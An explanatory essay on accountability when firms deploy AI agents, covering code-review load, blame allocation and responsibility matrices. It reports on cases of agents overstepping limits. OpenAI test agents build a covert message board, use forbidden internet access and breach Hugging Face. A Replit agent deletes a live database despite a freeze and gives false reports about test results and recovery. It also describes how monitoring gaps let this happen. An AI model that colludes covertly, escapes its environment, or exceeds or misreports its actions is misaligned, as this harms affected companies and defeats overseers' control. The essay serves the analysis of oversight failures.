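OpenAI ran the models as agents, in large numbers, and mostly meant to keep them apart. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI calls the result a message board. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using it, and also saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI describes this in one sentence of its technical report of 26 August, without identifying the team or saying whom it told, if anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But OpenAI's own account records no such decision until a month later.

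That decision came on 27 June, after a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that agents in the test were using the package server to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The word "advised" suggests that the decision was someone else's to make, perhaps the researchers running the test, but OpenAI does not say who received the advice.

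Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders of 27 June failed to act, as they had found the message board but saw no reason to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and took it down. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. OpenAI then reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know of the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although on-call staff had found the board eight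 days earlier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had built a new board by the evening of 8 July.

OpenAI's earlier public account was different. After the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise says the company cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's blog post three weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), instead describes the clearing as a side effect of rebuilding the server, and discloses the sighting in May. Perhaps the engineers who rebuilt the server knew about the messages and their leaders did not. The August talk may also have attributed to July an understanding that OpenAI reached only later.

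Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and this time they stopped it. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same credentials.

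### A server problem or a model problem

The late-May team and the July responders may have understood the notes differently. A security engineer would see agents leaving messages on a package server as misuse of the server, and would close the gap that allows it. A researcher who studies whether models follow their instructions would see agents cooperating when they are supposed to work alone, which reveals something about the model. Repairing the server would not change the model, and the agents would probably try again on the repaired server. OpenAI makes a similar point in its technical report, writing that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

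The sighting also mattered to the people training the models. The model that did most of the damage in July had been in training while the message board and the forbidden internet access were both available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced it and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. The company believes that training had reinforced the behaviour. A warning in May might therefore have led the researchers to change what the model was learning, as well as prompting an earlier investigation.

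This makes the case a cross-stage risk, much like the retailer's refunds. The people training the model, testing it and defending the server could each see part of the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often arise, among other ways, from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks".

OpenAI has not explained why the staff who knew about the board did not tell the security leadership. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that the company had not known about the covert communication when it responded in July. When reporters asked why nobody had told him, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. The May team may have assumed that the server's owners already knew, as employees did in the experiments on the voice bystander effect. Or its members may have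 seen models bend rules so often that another case looked ordinary, which would be the normalisation Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI has published nothing that favours either explanation.

### The emails to executives

At least one warning reached people who could act on it. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees raised an alarm with top executives months before the intrusion, writing in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's opening paragraphs.

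According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, staff also told the newspaper that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make most of the day-to-day security decisions. In the same summary, OpenAI says it takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The two employees are anonymous, and nothing in the published passages suggests that they foresaw an intrusion. But their complaint was about a safeguard that turned out to be missing from the tests that led to it. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on those tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

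If the newspaper's account is right, the executives had the warning and the authority to act on it, but they put the release schedule first, under the kind of pressure that Rasmussen thought pushes organisations towards accidents. A better route for warnings would therefore have made no difference. The employees needed someone who could require the executives to justify their answer.

### The new rules for escalation

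OpenAI plans several changes to how it responds when models misbehave. The company does not match each change to a date, but most correspond to something that went wrong between May and July.

| Change | What it is meant to do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | List the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level | The May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
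| Cross-functional responders | Specify which teams must join the response, including security and safety | The July response repaired the server but did not address the agents' communication |
| Decision rights | State who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | On-call staff advised against stopping in June, and tests restarted in July, without OpenAI saying who decided |
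| 30-minute rule | Have the paged teams pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The test continued after the alert of 27 June |

Much of the table describes intentions, because OpenAI was still writing the triggers and decision rights when it published the plan. The 30-minute rule, however, was already the expected practice. A responder who is unsure now has to pause, whereas in June the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

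The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the scan was real. But models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so a responder who traces a suspicious scan to that test may treat the alert as a false alarm. The rule works only if staff also check whether the agent stayed inside its environment.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, which the technical report dates to 14:43. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. Even if both steps had taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. However, OpenAI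 describes this deadline in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning, and the alert of 19 July came from a conventional security tool. The company would need to apply the same deadline to both.

More alerts alone might not have helped, because no rule required a pause in response to one. The security team received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, whereas the new monitors would have given only about a day's notice.

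OpenAI now also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, use tools in training or testing. This closes the gap the employees described in their emails, but none of the new rules deals with executives who reject a warning.

The escalation rules also rely on employees reporting what they see. In October, three former employees told NPR that OpenAI had dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came too late to explain anyone's silence in May, but whichever side is right, they may affect what other employees are willing to report.

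### How clear were the warnings at the time?

On the same day, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that some of its early warnings "should have triggered an earlier response" and in a technical report that they "could have". "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible. By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted that it did less than it should have, which is the admission that matters for accountability. Both sentences contain the phrase "the benefit of hindsight".

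The appeal to hindsight is worth considering. A research network probably produces many alerts, and outsiders know about these because an intrusion followed. Perrow noticed the same selection effect in accident inquiries. Stuckey also wrote that investigators' beliefs in early July were very different from what the company knows now.

This defence is most convincing for late May, when a team had seen one agent use the board and some forbidden internet access. It is weaker for 27 June, when responders had connected the board, the network scan and a particular test, although the technical report may describe their findings more clearly than they did. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had been involved in taking over an internal server. This was recognisably serious without hindsight, and the responders treated it that way, but they restarted the tests two days later.

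An unclear warning can also justify a pause. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000 in lost time and an intrusion would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5 per cent chance (50,000 ÷ 10,000,000) of preventing an intrusion, so a responder who is 98 per cent sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the test.

The same calculation can favour the on-call staff. If only one alert in a thousand comes before a real intrusion, a firm that pauses for all of them spends $50 million to prevent a $10 million loss. So judging the 27 June decision fairly depends partly on how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had rightly dismissed that spring, which the company has not published.

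### Was it mainly a technical failure?

A security engineer might explain the intrusion with little reference to teams. The agents used previously unknown flaws, including some in another company's software. On 8 July they found a different way out from the one OpenAI had just closed, so a fully informed leader might have approved the same repair and restart. Three of the four parts of OpenAI's plan concern security, monitoring and model training, and only the last concerns incident response. Weak security elsewhere also helped the agents. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said "the front door was left open" on some of the outside accounts they reached, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

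A team can stop a test without understanding the flaws involved. On 19 July OpenAI's responders began shutting ExploitGym down before anyone had connected it with Hugging Face, and they could have done so on 27 June with what they knew then. A pause would have given the people who had seen the agents communicating in May time to find the people who were about to restart the tests, though it would not have repaired the unknown flaws.

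The monitors were missing partly for organisational reasons. OpenAI already had the technology, but says in the technical report that it had historically concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work rather than on research. Two employees had apparently complained about the monitoring of tests. Technical weaknesses explain how the agents could get out, but not why the same kind of test was running again on 7 July.

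Even so, this probably does not meet the strict definition of the problem of many hands, under which no individual can reasonably be held responsible. Somebody advised against stopping the test, somebody approved the restart, and executives answered the emails. Each could explain a particular decision. Whether any of them was at fault depends on what they knew, which outsiders cannot tell.

### The outside review

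OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, after the tests had restarted.

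The review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the sighting in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. Almost all of its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. None covered what OpenAI's employees had known or decided. The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies were out of scope.

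OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked it. A more serious weakness, by their own account, is that they had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

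The review therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about accountability inside OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident's details. OpenAI's technical report does not supply the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed whom the May team told, who accepted the advice of 27 June, or what the person who approved the restart knew about the message board. It says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

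Fortune (2026) reported in September that two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the intrusion to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026).

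In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has given an account without yet facing a forum that can choose the questions. The outside investigators could question staff, but only within a scope agreed with the company. The members of Congress chose their own question but, according to Ryan, got no answer. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB could establish how Uber had supervised its test drivers. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable account of what its staff decided between late May and 7 July.

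## Approvals and named owners without the means to check

OpenAI has not said who approved restarting its tests in July. A firm can avoid this by recording who approves each decision, but the record is of little use if that person had no chance to understand what they approved. Suppose the retailer responds to its wrong refunds by making one senior engineer approve every change to the index, the permissions and the prompt. AI coding agents write most of these changes. She approves one that causes another failure, and the log names her as the approver.

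### The responsibility vacuum

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this situation as a responsibility vacuum, in which an organisation has taken a decision but nobody had both the authority to take it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to decide, whether or not the person understands the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could fail, well enough to answer for it. An expert lacks capacity if they have only three minutes to review the decision, or if they have a whole afternoon but no access to the code. The definition covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as a release or a payment.

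Whether a vacuum arises depends on two rates: *G*, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and *H*, the number a person can properly verify in that time. If the engineer reviews for six hours a day and needs 20 minutes per change, *H* is 360 ÷ 20 = 18 changes a day. She can understand everything she signs as long as the coding agents produce no more than 18 changes a day. If they produce 120, she has three minutes for each. She could instead check 18 properly and approve the other 102 unread, but she couldn't answer for the ones she hadn't read.

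Romanchuk and Bondar think that beyond some ratio of *G* to *H*, reviewers stop examining the changes and rely on signals such as a green tick from the automated tests. The log looks the same whether or not reviewers examined the changes. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the shift as abrupt but give no evidence for this, and a gradual decline in scrutiny would support their conclusion nearly as well.

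Most firms would respond by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can reduce real inspection. Reading a test result takes seconds and reading code takes minutes, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will spend more of it on results as their number grows. Eventually she may get out of the habit of opening the code, which lowers *H* further. But the tests show only that the code builds and passes whatever somebody thought to test. After a failure, the reviewer can cite the tests, which may have relied on the coding agent's own report that it had finished.

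This argument is about responsibility, and the effect on safety could be good or bad. Suppose 6 of the 120 changes are faulty, and in three minutes the engineer catches a third of the faults she sees. Without automated checks, four faults get through. If the checks catch half of the faults and she stops looking, three get through, so the firm is slightly safer although nobody understands what it released. Now suppose all six faults arise from combinations of changes, as the wrong refunds did, and each check tests one part. The checks catch none, so all six get through if she has stopped looking.

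### Code review when agents write the code

Romanchuk and Bondar offer schematic examples and no field data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. By April 2026 the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

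| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer gave written comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, as expected if *H* is fixed and *G* grows. However, a reviewer can read code carefully and have no comments. The share of changes that engineers later reversed also fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality according to He and colleagues, though many defects never lead to a reversal. Reviewers commented slightly more on AI-written code than on comparable changes, so they weren't neglecting it in particular.

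Reviewers may also relax with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. They approved 30.1 per cent of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. Their comments on specific lines became 22 per cent less frequent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so the agents may have improved instead.

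In popular open-source projects, much of the agents' code seems to get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests by agents, of which 61 per cent have no recorded review. People took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent, though maintainers may have looked at others without recording it. More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that review of agents' code has become more common and that projects seem to choose what to skip. In projects that accept some changes unreviewed, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests were accepted without review, compared with only 25 per cent of their bug fixes.

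Whether a person reviews a code change may depend more on how many changes the contributor submits than on whether an AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The accounts that submitted the most changes had the lowest rate of human review, below 30 per cent.

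These studies record reviews and comments, which are only indirect evidence of attention. None tested whether a reviewer could explain a change after approving it, which is what Romanchuk and Bondar mean by capacity.

### Blame for the nearest person

If the retailer's next failure is serious, its managers will probably look first at the engineer whose name is in the log. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) recounts that in 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the firm behind it. Uber's test driver, the only person prosecutors charged over the death in Tempe, is an obvious candidate, although she had also been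 watching a television show.

The engineer has the right to refuse a change, but some of the workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) had no such right. The study covered 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems at work. Doctors could overrule their systems and kept the final decision. Bank staff had to tell customers whether the software had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Another had seen two similar applicants get opposite answers and could only apologise.

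Lee and colleagues call these bank employees "explainers-of-record". They had to answer for decisions that they lacked the authority to change and the information to understand. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical event or a natural disaster. The managers might have judged these customers differently, but the software gave them little opportunity to add such facts.

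A person can also have formal authority but find it hard to use. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If his firm later blames him for a bad hire, it can truthfully say that he was free to disagree.

The sample is small. Nearly all the loan decisions came from banks and all the doctors from healthcare, so the problem may come from the industry rather than from how the firms used AI. Lee and colleagues also spoke only to workers, who have reasons to describe themselves as powerless. But a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, summarised by SmarterArticles, likewise found employees defending AI decisions they had not made. Employees who stopped learning anything from these conversations often came under pressure to accept whatever the AI decided.

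Management advice may add to the problem. In September 2026, according to SmarterArticles, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group reported that 72 per cent of their panel of 29 experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. They recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the firm that deploys it. A firm that only names people, which it can do in an afternoon by filling in a form, has mostly just decided whom to blame.

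### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). He had also told it to show him every change before making it (SFist, 2025).

Lemkin said the agent ignored clear instructions. He also alleged that it had hidden bugs behind fake data and false test reports, NDTV reported. He published screenshots in which the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". A model produces such a confession when somebody asks it to explain itself, and the text is weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent also can't face any consequences, so accepting its apology would leave nobody accountable.

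Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and did not blame the agent or the customer. He offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This remedy suggests that the fault lay with the platform, which had let the agent write to live data. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* notes that Lemkin's application and its database both ran on Replit. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because nothing stopped the agent from breaking it.

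After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Someone who relied on the agent's report would have given up. This is a small example of what Romanchuk and Bondar fear when approvals rest on what an agent says about its own work.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered at least two outages linked to its own AI tools. In the more serious one, in December, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes. It decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the summary in The Standard. Employees told the Financial Times that the AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that in both cases the engineers had not needed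 the second person's approval that is normally required (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the December interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

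The two sides disagree about how serious the December outage was and whether to call it an AI failure, but they agree that Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were too broad. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment. Calling the outage "user error" also places the blame on the engineer who used the tool. If the permissions were broader than expected, at least part of the fault lies with whoever grants or checks roles.

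A similar dispute followed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal note mentioned a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed new uses of AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI".

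Amazon's explanation makes that last claim hard to accept. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* reports that an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon is right in the narrow sense that AI wrote none of the faulty code, but the agent passed on an old page as if it were current, as the retailer's refund agent did. Amazon admitted that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

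| Incident | Who gave the access | Who approved the action | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit, through the design of its platform | Nobody | Replit's chief executive accepted it |
| AWS, December 2025 | Unclear, because Amazon blames a misconfigured role without naming who configured it | The engineer let Kiro make changes, with no second approval | The engineer, in Amazon's phrase "user error" |
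| Amazon's shopping site, early 2026 | Unclear | The engineer, on an AI agent's advice | The engineer, and partly Amazon's systems |

Only Amazon's cases resemble a moral crumple zone, though the company did not name the engineers. Lemkin was the person closest to Replit's failure, but he was a customer with a large audience, so Replit had good commercial reasons not to blame him.

After the shopping outages, Amazon planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to an email from the executive Dave Treadwell reported by Fortune (2026). This adds the second approval that was missing. But a senior engineer with ten such colleagues, each submitting twelve changes a day, would have 120 changes to approve daily.

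Other firms worry about inherited permissions too. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and analysed a survey of 370 executives. Agents usually run with their creator's access, so an employee who is allowed to see patients' records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't, who could then reach the records through it. Interviewees also feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks when no clear owner can switch them off. Among the executives, 80 per cent rated automatic blocks on forbidden actions as critical or highly critical, and 76 per cent gave audit trails the same rating. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and the survey measures demand for these safeguards, not their effectiveness.

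### An impossibility theorem

The failures so far seem avoidable with more time or narrower permissions. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no allocation of responsibility can be satisfactory. They consider people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop, for example a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then adapts to her corrections. They require responsibility for each outcome to meet four conditions:

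- Only those who helped cause the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The agents' autonomy limits how much anyone can foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, roughly how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let Λ be the smallest such product among the AI agents in the loop. Under the model's assumptions, nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, so nobody's share can be larger than that. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 100 per cent whenever

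Λ > 1 − 1/*n*,

and then the four conditions contradict one another. The threshold, which they call the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.67 for a loop of three.

| Invented example with a loop of three | Λ | Largest possible share each | Most that all three can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 82.5% | 248% |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 37.9% | 114% |
| The same trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 30% | 90% |

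Only the last row is above the threshold, with 10 per cent of the responsibility left over. The proof also assumes that each agent mixes what a person would have done with choices of its own, that the loop settles into a single stable result, and that having an effect on an outcome comes with some ability to foresee it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they acknowledge shows only that the model is internally consistent. They did not estimate Λ for any real firm.

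The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is hard to accept. Suppose a drunk driver's journey has a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, and it does. Under it, his share of the responsibility could be at most 0.01 per cent, and the rest would belong to nobody, although the case involves neither AI nor a loop. Most people would hold him fully responsible because he knew the kind of risk he was taking. Thompson's standard, under which executives must answer for mistakes of a kind they could expect, conflicts with the condition for the same reason.

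A firm below the threshold may still be in a bad position, because the theorem also lets AI agents bear responsibility. In the hospital example, the loop consists of one doctor and two AI systems. If Λ were 0.5, the doctor could bear at most half of the responsibility and the software would have to bear the rest, which would not help a patient's family. Adding members also raises the threshold, to 0.9 for a loop of ten, which implausibly implies that responsibility is easier to assign in larger groups.

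The retailer's refund agent does not adapt to its supervisors, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply, yet nobody owned the wrong refunds. The theorem is best read as a warning against dividing all responsibility after a loss according to what each person could have predicted. A firm can instead decide beforehand who will answer for one, whether or not that person could have predicted it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to groups.

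### Fewer changes, larger units or better evidence

Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out of the responsibility vacuum. A firm can produce fewer decisions, make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system, or let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation. With the last option, the firm is honest about who decides but no longer holds any individual responsible.

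Limiting the retailer's agents to 18 changes a day would waste 85 per cent of what they can produce. It makes more sense to limit only the dangerous changes. If 15 of the 120 can move money or delete data, the engineer can check those in five hours and spend the sixth on three of the others. But somebody has to sort the changes first, and they might have mistaken the prompt edit that let the refund agent settle conflicts by itself for a harmless change of wording. He et al. advise firms to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

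Some teams refuse certain uses of AI. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, designers and developers at three large technology companies described narrowing or dropping a model's task when they could not settle who would be accountable for the result. One engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

If the engineer owns a batch, she vouches for the day's changes as a whole rather than for each one, and can use her six hours to check 18 of them chosen at random. If 6 of the 120 are faulty and she recognises every fault she sees, the chance that her sample contains at least one is about 63 per cent. Over five such days it is more than 99 per cent, so she would almost certainly learn within a week that the agents' work was bad. But a single disastrous change has only a 15 per cent chance of being in the sample. Batch ownership therefore suits frequent, moderate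 faults, but a firm still has to check rare and irreversible actions one by one.

A system's owner also needs the power to act on what she finds. In the experiments with AI teams, for example, the safety lead could change any coder's files. If the retailer makes the owner answer for all refunds but lets the platform team control the payment limit, she takes on more of the blame without gaining more control.

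Better evidence could raise *H*. Romanchuk and Bondar doubt that this solves the problem, since agents can always speed up more than reviewers do. This example supports their doubt. If better evidence halved the time per change, the engineer could verify 36 changes a day, but she would need to spend only three minutes on each to verify all 120. Still, a firm doesn't have to produce as many changes as its agents can write, so doubling *H* helps if the firm also limits *G*.

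Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes proof that people followed a process from evidence that lets somebody reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. A log of approvals is proof of process. Evidence for reconstructing the refund agent's decision would include the policy pages it retrieved, the prompt and payment limit in force, and the reason for the last change to each. Solozobov concedes that even a full record cannot show whether a person who overruled a system had really thought about it.

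Disclosure rules may also help reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research that found more disclosure of AI use and more extensive review discussions in open-source projects with policies on AI-written contributions. This may be partly because careful projects are more likely to adopt such policies.

The bank employees in Lee and colleagues' study wanted to know which factors had led to a loan refusal and what the customer could change to get a different answer. That information would have let them explain the decision, but to correct it they would also have needed a way to record, for example, that a bankruptcy followed a medical emergency, and to have the bank reconsider the loan.

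## How companies and laws assign ownership of shared risks

The retailer has several ways to assign responsibility for preventing wrong refunds. Banks and engineering companies developed most of them long before AI agents existed, and large firms usually combine two or three. Each method closes one gap in responsibility but tends to leave another.

### One named owner

The simplest arrangement is to make one person accountable for the agent's refunds as a whole. Staff who notice something odd then know whom to tell. Choosing that person is difficult. The head of engineering can give orders to all three teams but may go months without looking at the agent. The product manager sees it every day but can't change the payment limit, because the platform team doesn't report to her.

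The retailer could avoid this by giving the product manager one narrow power over other teams' work. She could switch off the agent's payments, or return its limit to $50, without asking anybody. She would still need the platform team to raise the limit. An unnecessary pause wastes some employees' time, so it is fairly safe to let one person impose these restrictions on her own.

Ownership also lapses. If the product manager moves to another department, her name may stay on the list of owners for a year. A firm can guard against this with a rule that an agent loses its payment permission when its owner leaves and nobody has accepted the job, because somebody will then complain within a day that payments have stopped.

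### A responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix lists tasks and assigns people to each. Project managers often call it a RACI chart, for "responsible, accountable, consulted and informed". "Responsible" here means only doing the work. The usual rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person. A matrix for the refund agent might look like this:

| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
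|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy pages | Data engineers | Head of data | Legal staff | Product team |
| Set payment limits | Platform engineers | Head of platform | Warehouse | Finance |
| Write the prompt | Product designers | Product manager | Support | Data team |
| Test that the complete agent follows current policy | Engineers from all three teams | The agent's owner | Support | Finance |
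| Pause the agent's payments | Support manager on call | The agent's owner | Nobody | All three teams |

If the retailer had written only the first three rows, the agent would still have refunded the headphones, even if everyone had followed them and the head of platform had consulted the warehouse about the new limit and informed the finance department. A matrix based on a list of existing work leaves out the last two rows because nobody was doing that work.

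It helps to start from losses instead of tasks. The retailer could list how the agent might cost it money or harm a customer, then ask who would have to explain each loss. It isn't obvious who would have to explain the agent applying an old policy, which shows that a row is missing. This method only works for losses that somebody thinks of.

The word "consulted" can also mislead. A support manager whom the product team consults about a prompt cannot block it, but the firm may later treat her as having agreed to it. In the last row, nobody needs to be consulted, because a call at three in the morning would delay the pause.

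### Committees and the three lines model

A committee with members from every team can bring together facts that a matrix leaves separate. If one had met in July, a platform engineer could have mentioned the $500 limit when the product team described the new prompt. But members have to raise the relevant facts, and the engineer might not have mentioned the limit, since the platform team thought of it as a change for the warehouse.

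Committees are also slow. The agent's components change about three times a week. If a committee met every two weeks and considered every change, it would have about six on each agenda, and the average change would wait a week. A product team that can edit a prompt in minutes will soon find reasons not to send its edits to the committee. And if the members approve a change by consensus, no one person is accountable for it. A chair who makes and signs the final decision avoids this problem, but the chair then becomes the named owner and the other members become advisers.

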